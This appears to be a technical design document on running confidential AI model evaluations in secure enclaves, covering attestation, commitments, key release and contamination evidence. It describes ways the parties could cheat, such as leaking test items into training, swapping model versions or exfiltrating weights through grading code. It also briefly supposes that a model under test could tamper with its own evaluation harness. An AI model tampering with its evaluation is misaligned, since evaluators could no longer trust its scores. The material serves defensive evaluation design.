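# Protocol design for mutually confidential model evaluation in secure enclaves

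## Why weights and test questions both need protecting, and what an enclave offers

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a set of questions or tasks and grading its answers, usually to produce a score. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside organisations evaluate them too, including government AI safety institutes, non-profit auditors, and groups that maintain benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with answers or grading rules.

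Mutually confidential evaluation lets an outside evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The owner of a commercial model keeps its weights secret, because anyone who has these billions of numbers produced by training, along with suitable code, has the model. The evaluator keeps the test items secret, because a model that has trained on them can score well without the ability that the test should measure. Both sides send their secrets, encrypted, to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave runs code that both sides have approved and releases only the agreed results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls such a test a double-blind evaluation.

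Suppose, as a concrete case, that an evaluator has written 400 secret questions and wants to know how a company's secret model answers them.

### The two usual arrangements

Outside evaluators mostly use an application programming interface (API), which sends their text to the model on the owner's servers and returns its answers. The servers must process the 400 questions in plain text, so the owner can log them. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, could not establish whether such terms apply to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them. Trask and colleagues grant that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test prompts confidential, but they worry that a stored prompt could accidentally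 end up in a later training run, perhaps without either side ever noticing.

Some benchmark makers have planned for this exposure. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has one entirely private test set and a second, "semi-private" set for commercial models, which its makers accept may leak.

The API also leaves the evaluator unsure which model has answered. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner could serve one version for the test and sell another to customers. The owner faces some risk too. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe attackers who systematically query an evaluation API to reconstruct how a model works, which they consider within the reach of hobby hackers.

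In the opposite arrangement, the owner gives the weights to the evaluator, who runs the test on its own machines and keeps the 400 questions private. With open-weight models, the evaluator can simply download the published weights. With a proprietary model, the owner would be handing over a complete copy of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and would have to rely on the evaluator to keep it secure. Tlaie and Farrell list ways a model could be lost during a remote evaluation, ranging from login details in an unsecured repository and unpatched software to a state espionage campaign. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

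Other arrangements have been proposed. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the owner's premises, but they consider this unfeasible for now because no international body could oversee it. It would also leave the model on the owner's machines, and Bucknall and colleagues object that proposals of this kind again let the owner see the evaluator's questions. A neutral intermediary with access to both the weights and the questions would solve the problem if both sides trusted it and the owner gave up some control. Cryptography may one day remove the need for trust altogether. In *Confidential computing* (2025), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre names fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without ever decrypting it, as the likely long-term answer, but judges present methods too inefficient for general use.

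### What leaked questions do to a score

The best controlled evidence comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around a hundred copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, the contaminated models fell back to the level of the clean ones, so they had memorised solutions rather than learned mathematics.

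Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the text of the correct solutions. They fitted it to the curve L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)), where C is the computing power used for training and R is the number of leaked copies. E(R) is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. It dropped from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. With even one copy, almost all the models had a lower loss than the irreducible error for clean training text. If the curve holds indefinitely, a single leak therefore reduces loss more than unlimited computing power could without one. The models were tiny by current standards, and the study used only one benchmark. The researchers expect that the exact thresholds may shift at larger scale.

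Contamination in later training stages takes far fewer repetitions than the ten-copy threshold suggests. An evaluator therefore can't rely on that threshold, even though 400 questions that pass once through an API are unlikely to appear a hundred times in a training corpus. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 53.27% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on about 10,000 clean samples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks in full. The same model averaged 42.47% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean samples.

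It is harder to establish how often such leaks happen in practice. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 open models and concluded that about half had probably trained on benchmark data. Trask and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of leakage, but the figure refers mainly to training splits, the practice questions that benchmark makers publish alongside the test. The paper found less evidence of training on the test questions themselves, though one small model, Qwen-1.8B, could complete every sampled snippet from 25 MATH test problems.

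*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from pretraining) by giving each a few solved examples and one question, then letting it write past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test set, in order and with their answers, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. Under a strict matching rule, it reproduced 96.3% of the coding benchmark HumanEval and 85.4% of the science quiz OpenBookQA, compared with 9.1% and zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. Two models lost 1.5 points or less, a third lost 5.0, and ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving from first place to last. This method overstates the damage, since a model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them.

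In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of the same questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By their account, most contamination raises all models' scores together. However, their sample consists of older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and when they added a model deliberately trained on the test items of one mathematics benchmark, that model ranked 10 places lower on the paraphrases than on the originals.

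A safety evaluator usually cares more about a model's score than its rank, because the question is whether the model can do a certain thing. Xiao and Cheng find a large effect on scores. Models fine-tuned on leaked test sets gained 0.187 in accuracy on the original wording compared with the paraphrase, or about 75 extra correct answers on a 400-question test.

All of these studies concern public benchmarks. They show how leaked items affect a score, but not how often a developer's API logs end up in training data. Xiao and Cheng note that a provider who wants to hide contamination can evade every current detection method, so such a leak would be difficult to catch afterwards. That is a good reason to keep the questions from the model owner.

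### What else each side hides, and what each needs

Weights and test questions are the obvious secrets, but Bucknall and colleagues list others and define when a privacy problem exists. Each side has a private set P, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R, the part of the other's information that it needs for the evaluation. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private, so that P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) is non-empty. The problem is mutual when the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to keep private, so that P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) is non-empty too.

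On the owner's side the private set can include:

- the model's architecture and training methods
- the training data, which may hold personal or copyrighted material
- the procedure for sampling answers
- the workings of the safeguards, which would help people who want to get around them
- the existence of versions without safeguards

Evaluators often want several of these. To find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, for instance, they need a version that does not refuse, and to interpret any score they need to know which version they tested.

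Evaluators may want to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, the speed and other signs, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Volkswagen could write this software because it knew the test procedure in detail. Similarly, a model owner who knows that a classifier is scored only on its true positive rate can raise that rate by allowing more false positives. Some test sets, such as questions on cyberattacks that draw on national-security knowledge, are also dangerous in themselves.

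Model owners need assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and handles the model securely, though Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners may have no direct need to read the test questions. The simplest way to get this assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, but that reveals the questions. An enclave is attractive because it lets the owner check the software in advance instead of watching the test.

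There are arguments against secrecy. After seeing the report of an early outside audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic remarked that it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from deeper access to the model, though they would have to rediscover some things the owner already knows. They also take seriously the objection that secret tests escape public scrutiny, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators. Neither objection applies to the test items themselves, because an evaluator can discuss its approach with the owner and still withhold the 400 questions.

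### What an enclave does

Computers routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit across a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute on it. On an ordinary rented server, the operator can read the decrypted data in memory. Enclaves prevent this by keeping the data encrypted in memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains that the processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs only to the running program. It then works on the plain data inside the enclave, isolated from all other software, and encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. The chip creates the memory key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so an operator who copied the memory chips would get only ciphertext.

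An enclave can protect part of a single program, as Intel's SGX does, or a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares physical hardware with others, and a protected one is called a confidential virtual machine. Evaluations of language models tend to use confidential virtual machines because existing software runs in them without changes. The protection must also cover the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can run in a confidential mode next to a processor with TDX. The security firm CENSUS examined this pairing on Google's cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, using an Intel service to check the processor and an NVIDIA service to check the GPU. An evaluator who checks only the processor therefore has no proof about the GPU, unless the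 software in the enclave checks the GPU itself.

A distant evaluator needs remote attestation, in addition to encryption, to verify that there is an enclave at the other end and check what code it runs. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a short cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement, which changes if even one bit of the software changes. The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the silicon. Anyone can check the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes.

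The evaluator supplies a fresh random number, called a nonce, which must appear in the attestation report so that the host cannot replay an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at start-up, which lets the evaluator check that the encrypted connection used to send the questions ends inside that enclave. The owner makes the same checks before sending the weights.

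Cloud companies sell enclaves to protect one customer from the cloud. An evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes in two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Both read the program, check that the enclave's measurement matches it, and send their numbers.

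The millionaires are safe because both can read the whole program and see that it does nothing else. A measurement identifies the software as loaded, but it does not show whether the software has flaws or what it will do later, so it does not replace that reading. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs an SSH server, a standard tool for remote login. An administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the code, while the evaluator goes on trusting the old measurement. The approved program could also copy all 400 questions to the owner, and the measurement would still be correct. A hash taken at loading time does not change when something alters the code afterwards. There is therefore reason to doubt the speculation, near the end of their paper, that a hash mismatch would halt the enclave if a model under test tampered with its own harness (the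 code that feeds it questions and collects its answers). Stopping such a model would take software that keeps checking during the run.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the secrets to stay secret. ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part, which is the chip, its memory encryption and its firmware, and the user's part, which is the software inside the enclave. For a confidential virtual machine, that software consists of boot firmware, an operating system and the application, here the model server, the harness and the grader. A flaw in any layer can expose both the weights and the test questions.

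Outsiders have to trust the manufacturer about most of its part, because they cannot inspect it. The user's part can in principle be inspected. Reproducible builds let anyone turn public source code into the identical binary, which connects the measurement to code that people can read. ANSSI warns that cloud providers often insert their own firmware into the user's part, and that the attestation report may not cover every layer.

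### Who might cheat, and how

Four parties have a hand in the test, and each could profit from breaking the rules.

| Party | What it could gain | How it might try |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | A better score for this model or the next | Copy the questions into training data, submit a different version from the one it sells, or stop a run that is going badly |
| Evaluator | Weights, architecture or code that cost millions to develop | Hide instructions in the grading code that smuggle parts of the model out with the results |
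| Host, which runs the machine | Either secret, or payment for computing that it never did | Read the memory, load other software than the parties agreed on, or invent results |
| Chip maker | Little commercially, though a government might compel it | Misuse its certification keys, so that a fake enclave passes as genuine |

Memory encryption and attestation protect against the host. They do little against the model owner and the evaluator, who supply the code and data that go into the enclave. Protection against those two depends on the approved software and its rules about what may leave. The design does not defend against the chip maker, whose certificates everyone else relies on. The NCSC says that confidential computing reduces dependence on the cloud provider but adds dependence on the hardware vendor.

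The host may also be one of the two parties. According to Trask and colleagues, the side that starts the enclave gains only the power to switch it off and cannot see its contents. The evaluator should still consider who fills which role, because a model owner that is also the cloud provider, as Google was in its Gemini pilot, has both the most interest in the questions and physical control of the machine.

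The arrangement assumes that the host and the chip maker do not collude. The host has the machine but cannot forge the chip maker's certificates, because only the chip maker has the certification keys. Together they could set up an ordinary server, sign a false report showing the approved measurement, and receive the weights and the 400 questions unencrypted. The NCSC considers such collusion possible in theory but extremely difficult to carry out, let alone keep secret.

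ANSSI is more sceptical, and not only about collusion. Chip vendors don't promise to withstand physical attacks, and ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such an administrator to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. This is a bigger concern for the owner of the weights than for the evaluator. Most test sets would most likely leak through a careless log or a stray copy, and an enclave with sound software guards well against both. Frontier weights may attract state espionage, which Tlaie and Farrell put at the top of their threat scale, and a state would have the means to attack the machine physically. The protocol assumes that nobody has broken the hardware.

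## How a two-sided enclave evaluation runs, step by step

A complete evaluation has eleven steps. The two parties agree on the harness. The host then boots the enclave, which generates a key pair and attests to both parties. Each party checks the measurements, commits to its secret and releases its key. The enclave then decrypts both secrets, runs the test, releases the result and shuts itself down.

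No single published design spells out every step. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, with pseudocode for an enclave that tests an encrypted model on an encrypted test set and publishes a signed result. It leaves out defences against replayed messages but says that real systems need them. Other designs fill this gap and others. In the example, the host is a cloud company that neither the model owner nor the evaluator trusts.

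### The notation

Schnabl and colleagues build their protocol from three operations.

Key encapsulation (KEM) lets a sender share a secret key with anyone whose public key it knows:

- (pk, sk) ← KEM.KeyGen() creates a public key pk and a private key sk.
- (c, k) ← KEM.Encapsulate(pk) gives the sender a new secret key k and an encrypted form of it, c.
- k ← KEM.Decapsulate(sk, c) turns c back into k, which only the holder of sk can do.

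Authenticated encryption (AEAD) uses k to encrypt the data itself:

- x̂ ← AEAD.Encrypt(k, x) produces the ciphertext x̂.
- x ← AEAD.Decrypt(k, x̂) recovers the data, and fails if anyone has altered x̂.

Attestation is written A = (d, m, σ) ← Attest(d). Software in the enclave passes data d to the chip, which adds the enclave's measurement m and signs both, producing the signature σ. The hash of x is H(x), and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

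### Agreeing on the harness

The owner and the evaluator first agree on the source code of everything that will run in the enclave, from the boot firmware to the model server and the harness. They can do this without showing each other any secrets. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot in which each organisation supplied a mock version of its secret, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks, and both organisations reviewed and signed it.

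The software image must not contain any secrets. Anyone who holds the image can reverse-engineer it, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights, the questions and any secret grading code therefore arrive later, encrypted.

The enclave runs a compiled image, so both sides need to check that the image matches the source code they agreed on. If the owner builds it alone, they can add a line that copies the 400 questions out of the enclave. With a reproducible build, each side compiles the agreed source and checks that the results match. Both then know the measurement to expect, written m*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that compiling the program, building the container around it and packaging the enclave image must all be reproducible. Where a stage is not, they suggest comparing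 the binary with the source using analysis tools, or using an image that a third party has built and checked.

Matching builds do not rule out a fault in tools that both sides share. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about enclave build tools that the vendor's website served over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have altered them in transit. Two parties who compile with the same altered tools will get the same wrong measurement.

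### Booting the enclave and creating its keys

The host boots the image, and the chip measures it. Neither party has sent any secrets yet, but the host can prepare to steal them by booting a different image, or by booting the right one in debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program from outside. The parties cannot prevent this, but they can detect it in the attestation report and withhold their secrets.

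Software in the enclave now runs KEM.KeyGen(), and sk stays in the enclave's encrypted memory. The key pair must be new at every boot. Anyone with the image could read a private key built into it. If several runs used the same pair, the host could record the encrypted weights from one run and replay them in a later one, and the evaluator would be testing an old model.

### Attesting to both parties

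The owner and the evaluator each send the enclave a nonce, n_O and n_E. The enclave asks the chip for a report that covers its public key and both nonces, and sends the report to both parties:

A₁ = Attest(pk, n_O, n_E)

Existing hardware can carry these values. For example, reports from Amazon's Nitro enclaves have optional fields for a public key, a nonce and other data.

If the report left out pk, the host could forward a genuine report with its own public key, and both parties would encrypt their secrets for the host.

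The need for nonces is less obvious. Schnabl and colleagues include only pk in their report. Replaying an old report is usually harmless because the private key was lost with the old enclave, so nobody can decrypt what the parties send. But if the host extracted an enclave's private key, perhaps in a single physical attack, then without nonces it could show that enclave's genuine report to every later evaluator who had approved the same harness. On Nitro, the host could do this only briefly, because the certificate behind a report expires three hours after issue.

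The processor's report does not cover the GPU. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a chain that reaches it:

1. The processor measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the operating system, which includes a small module that the team added.
2. The module has the GPU attested too. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and compares its signed measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.
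3. A separate key service checks both reports and gives the module a signing key.
4. The module measures the AI program itself and signs the result.
5. The key service checks this last measurement and only then releases the secrets.

The whole chain took about 1.18 seconds on average, including 0.015 seconds for the program's own attestation. This is probably an underestimate, because the verifying software ran on the same machine and the team skipped Intel's signature check, which did not recognise their pre-production processor, and GPU measurements that the software did not recognise.

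### Checking the report

Before sending anything, each party checks that:

- the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate
- its own nonce appears in the report
- the measurement m equals m*
- debug mode is off
- the firmware is no older than a version it has chosen
- the GPU passes the same kind of check

Only the chip maker can rebuild the firmware from source, so everyone else has to rely on the firmware's version number. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip derives its signing key partly from that number, which prevents a machine from claiming to run newer firmware than it does.

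Each party has to run these checks itself. If the evaluator relied on the owner's word that the report was fine, an owner who wanted the questions could have the host boot an image with one altered line, and the evaluator would send it all 400 questions.

Using an outsider raises the same problem in a milder form. In the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. A relying party that uses someone else as its verifier has to trust that verifier with its secret.

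Trask and colleagues note that an evaluator can safely let auditors rebuild the image and report the expected measurement, because every honest rebuilder gets the same value and a single published mismatch exposes a false one. Checking the live report can't be safely delegated in the same way, because only the party that chose the nonce knows that the report is fresh. Their own pilot fell short of this design because Google owned the model and its services both signed and verified the attestation report. The team lists this among the things to improve.

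### Committing to the weights and the questions

The owner now hashes its weights W, and the evaluator hashes its test set T together with a random value r, called a salt:

h_W = H(W)

t = H(r ‖ T)

They send these commitments directly to each other, not through the host, and must do so before either releases a key. After that, the owner cannot substitute a different model without changing h_W, and the evaluator cannot swap in harder questions without changing t. *Golden Grain* (2020), a design for a marketplace in trained models, uses the same idea. A seller publishes a commitment to a model, and the enclave checks that the model it loads matches.

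The commitments also let the enclave reject files from impostors. Anyone can encrypt a file with the enclave's public key, so a host could pose as the evaluator and send questions designed to draw out the model's secrets. Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode has no step in which the enclave checks who sent the model or the test set. The simplest remedy is for each party to include the other's commitment in its encrypted message. The enclave then hashes the model and test set it received and stops if either hash differs from the commitment the other party sent.

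The salt is needed because an unsalted hash hides its input only if nobody can guess it. Suppose the evaluator commits to each question separately, so that it can reveal a few later, and the owner suspects that the questions come from a known bank of 5,000 multiple-choice items with four possible answers each. The owner can hash all 20,000 combinations in a fraction of a second and find the matches. A single unsalted hash of the whole set is much harder to guess, because there are far too many ways to choose 400 items from 5,000 to try them all. But if the owner had a suspected copy of the set, say from old API logs, it could still use the hash to confirm that the copy was right.

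A random 256-bit salt defeats both attacks because the owner would have to guess the salt as well. The evaluator still can't switch to a different test set, since finding another salt and test set with the same hash is infeasible. Schnabl and colleagues publish the hash of the audit code and dataset without a salt. Weights don't need a salt because nobody can guess billions of numbers, though anyone with a copy of the weights can recognise them from h_W.

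*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a provider could also use such a hash to show that successive models improve on the same private benchmark, without publishing the benchmark. A salted commitment works too, provided the evaluator keeps the same salt.

A commitment fixes which model ran, but it doesn't show how many others the owner tried first. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI lab that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published only the best, which it could have done even with a valid commitment for each variant.

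### Releasing the keys

Weights are too large to upload at the last minute, so the owner encrypts them in advance with a data key K_W and stores the ciphertext wherever is convenient. The evaluator encrypts its test set and salt with its own data key, K_T. The two parties can then release their secrets by sending the enclave two short messages.

The owner runs (c_O, k_O) ← KEM.Encapsulate(pk) and sends c_O and AEAD.Encrypt(k_O, K_W ‖ t).

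The evaluator runs (c_E, k_E) ← KEM.Encapsulate(pk) and sends c_E and AEAD.Encrypt(k_E, K_T ‖ h_W).

The host carries these messages and can keep copies of them and of the encrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may store stolen ciphertext and decrypt it later, using better computers or a leaked key. Schnabl and colleagues used conventional cryptographic algorithms in their prototype, but note that quantum-resistant ones may be preferable in real systems.

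The alternatives to sending keys straight to the enclave differ mainly in who reads the attestation report and therefore decides where the keys go.

| Route for the key | Who checks the report | Whom it adds to the trusted parties |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the enclave | The party itself, at every run | Nobody |
| The party's own key service | Software on the party's own server | Nobody outside the party, but errors in that software now matter |
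| The cloud provider's key service | The provider | The provider, and anyone who can edit the key's access rules |
| A verification service run by the cloud provider or chip maker | That service | The service's operator |
| A key service inside an enclave | The key service | The authors of its code, unless the party reviews it |

A party can automate the direct route by running its own key service. The enclave sends its report to the service, which verifies it and returns the data key encrypted under the enclave's public key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider such a service hard to build well, because it has to protect its keys, accept outside connections and check attestation reports correctly. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, customers who use an outside key service must write the attestation checks themselves.

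A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option. AWS will decrypt a data key for a Nitro enclave and return it encrypted under the public key in the enclave's report, so the plain key never crosses the network. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who has taken over the owner's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's access rules and decrypt the weights without an enclave. The provider could also bypass the rules, so relying on its service defeats much of the purpose of an enclave.

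The key service can also run inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing model weights as requiring this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Running the service this way is awkward because many enclaves lose their data when they stop, so the service must stay on permanently or store its keys safely elsewhere. Schambach and colleagues use such a service, which users can attest before trusting it.

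An evaluation platform can also mediate between the parties. In *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), both sides encrypt their secrets under the enclave's public key. For each evaluation, the platform issues a one-off certificate, signed by its own certificate authority, which the participants use to recognise each other. Anyone who controls that authority could issue a certificate to an impostor, so both sides also have to trust the platform.

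The parties can choose different routes. An owner who tests and serves a model every day probably needs a key service. The evaluator with 400 questions has one small file and perhaps a few runs a year, so sending the key directly takes little more than a few minutes. The evaluator should be most wary of a cloud provider's key service when the provider also owns the model, as Google did in the Gemini pilot.

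### Sealing the questions to one harness

If the evaluator leaves its encrypted questions in storage between runs, sealing ensures that only the approved harness can open them. On AWS, the evaluator writes the expected measurement into the access rules for K_T, and the key service refuses requests from any enclave whose signed report shows a different measurement.

Suppose the owner later changes one line so that the grader accepts blank answers as correct. The new image has a different hash, so its measurement no longer equals m*. The key service therefore does not release K_T, and the 400 questions stay encrypted. A harmless bug fix also changes the measurement, so the evaluator has to review and approve the new version before the questions can be decrypted.

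Sealing covers only what the chip measured. If the image fetches the harness after booting, someone can change the harness without changing the measurement, and the key service will still release the key. The harness has to be part of the image, or measured software has to hash it before the key service releases any secrets, as Schambach and colleagues' kernel module does.

The evaluator must also withdraw approval from old versions. If a version turns out to have a security flaw and its measurement stays in the access rules, an attacker can boot that version and use it to get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

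A matching measurement also does not limit the number of runs. A host working with the owner could boot the approved harness 20 times and test 20 versions of the model on questions that the evaluator meant to use once. A counter in a file would not help much, because the host controls storage outside the enclave and could supply an old copy. *Golden Grain* lists this rollback attack among the threats to a marketplace enclave. One remedy is to keep the key service offline except when a run is due, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise for especially risky models. The evaluator can get the same effect by sending the key directly, because nothing runs until they send it. Including the owner's commitment h_W in that message limits the run to one model.

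### Running the test and signing the result

The enclave recovers k_O and k_E with sk, uses them to obtain the data keys, and decrypts the weights and the questions. It recomputes H(W) and H(r ‖ T) and compares them with the commitments the parties sent. If the hashes match, the harness feeds the 400 questions to the model and grades the answers.

An administrator may try to get in while the test runs, as in the earlier remote login example. Many cloud services use Kubernetes, software that launches and manages programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. They defend against this by giving the keys to the measured program instead of the whole virtual machine, and by disabling the operating system's functions for copying memory.

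The model and the grading code could also attack the evaluation from inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues run both in a sandbox that prevents them from interfering with the software that hashes the inputs and signs the result.

When the test ends, the enclave asks the chip for a second report:

A₂ = Attest(h_W, h_H, t, n_O, n_E, R)

R is the result, for instance 287 correct answers out of 400, and h_H is the hash of the harness. If the harness is part of the boot image, the measurement already covers it. A separate hash is needed when the evaluator's secret grading code arrives encrypted, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design. The enclave encrypts R and A₂ for the parties named in the release policy.

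The recipients check the signature, the measurement, the commitments and their nonces. If the report omitted R, whoever carried the message could change 287 to 312. If it omitted the hashes, the owner could present one model's genuine score as another's, and if it omitted the nonces, someone could present an old score as new.

Schnabl and colleagues publish the result itself. If the parties want to keep the score private, they shouldn't publish its hash either, at least without a salt. A test with 400 questions has only 401 possible scores, so anyone could hash them all and find the match.

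The signed report can also be useful after the evaluation. In a further protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, a company serves its model to customers from an enclave that first downloads the published report. The enclave hashes the model's weights and shuts down if they differ from the tested weights. Each customer then receives a signed record that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer. This could stop an owner from submitting one version for testing and selling another, which API testing does not prevent. It works only if the owner also serves its customers from enclaves.

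### Destroying the enclave

The approved code ends by shutting down the enclave, and the chip then discards the memory key. If the enclave stayed on, both secrets would remain in its memory, where a flaw discovered later could expose them. Text left over from one evaluation could also leak into the next. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this by using a fresh enclave with empty memory for every session.

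The parties can read that last instruction in the source code, but they cannot watch the enclave carry it out. A host might pause the machine just before the shutdown and leave it paused. The owner and the evaluator can at least withdraw any standing permission to use their keys, so nobody can open the stored files again.

### What a design document can and cannot show

A reader can check from the written design that these steps fit together. For example, the evaluator releases its data key only to an enclave that has the expected measurement and has answered a fresh nonce, and it sends its questions only encrypted under that key. A reader can also spot missing steps, such as the nonces and the salt in *Attestable Audits*, but can't tell from the design whether anyone's code follows it.

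The pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* shows how small a departure can be. It contains three slips that the paper's prose does not share:

- In the audit protocol, the enclave recovers the auditor's key from the model developer's message. It would get the wrong key, decryption would fail, and the audit would stop.
- In the same protocol, the final attestation covers the hashes of the model and the audit but leaves out R. The score could change on its way to the public log without invalidating the signature.
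- In the protocol that prepares a compressed model, the enclave encrypts the model with c instead of k. Since c has already crossed the network in the open, anyone who recorded it could decrypt the compressed weights.

These are most likely typing errors, and nothing suggests that the team's software contains them. If it did, the first test run would reveal the wrong key. The misplaced c would show up when the developer tried to open the compressed model with k, unless the developer's software made the same mistake. The missing R would be harder to notice, because the enclave would still produce a correct score and a valid signature. To find it, someone would have to compare the code, or the data the chip signed, with the design. Anyone relying on the code would also have to confirm that the running enclave's measurement matches it.

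## Approving code that the other side may not read in full

The evaluator releases its key only to an enclave with the approved measurement. A backdoor in the approved software would still pass attestation, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out, so somebody has to read the code first.

The two millionaires could read their whole program because it was short and contained no secrets. In an evaluation, reading the owner's inference code, which turns weights and a question into an answer, would reveal the model's architecture, and reading the evaluator's grading code would reveal what the test rewards. Even the size of the weights or the serving code can be highly sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post for the enclave company Tinfoil.

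### Moving the secrets out of the code

The simplest solution is to have no secret code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, a program that receives the weights and a description of the architecture as encrypted data and then runs the model. Everyone can read the loader, and it may seldom need to change because it can run many models.

The evaluator can also make its code public and keep its secrets in data. If the 400 questions are multiple choice, the grader only has to compare letters with an answer key, which is data. Even a grader that uses a second language model to judge written answers can be public code with a secret prompt.

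The evaluator, as well as the owner, has to be able to read the loader's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "shared-source" arrangement in which only the model owner and the service provider can read the code. The evaluator would then have to rely on their assurances when approving a program it couldn't read.

This approach fails when the model uses an operation the loader doesn't support. A description file can list standard layer types and their sizes as data, but a new kind of layer needs new code. The owner can publish that code and reveal the layer, or the parties can extend the loader until a description file can express any computation. Such a file is a program, and the evaluator is again approving something it can't read. The Gemini pilot had this problem. The team judged that rebuilding the model from open-source layers was too much work, and the evaluator accepted code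 it could not fully inspect.

Public source helps only if the running binary matches it, so both sides build the image and compare the results. Two builds of the same source often differ even without tampering, because compilers and packaging tools record the time, folder name or file order, or because one build downloaded a newer version of a library. To get identical results, the parties fix all these inputs and identify each library by its hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to Bazel, a build tool that supports this for images on Google's Confidential Space.

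The operating system underneath is harder to verify. Trask and colleagues report that the Confidential Space system is open source, that its reference values are public and that outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because it requires a private signing key as an input. An evaluator on that platform therefore relies on Google's published reference value for the operating system.

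Some of the chip vendor's code is easier to check than Trask and colleagues suggest by calling it closed. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* notes that Intel publishes the source of its TDX modules with extensive documentation and reproducible builds. AMD has also published its SEV firmware, but without even basic documentation.

A reproducible build preserves any flaw in the source. An image with a Python interpreter and a deep learning library contains far more code than two organisations can read for one test. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image, adding only what the program needs, and auditing the result.

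### Mock models and mock test sets

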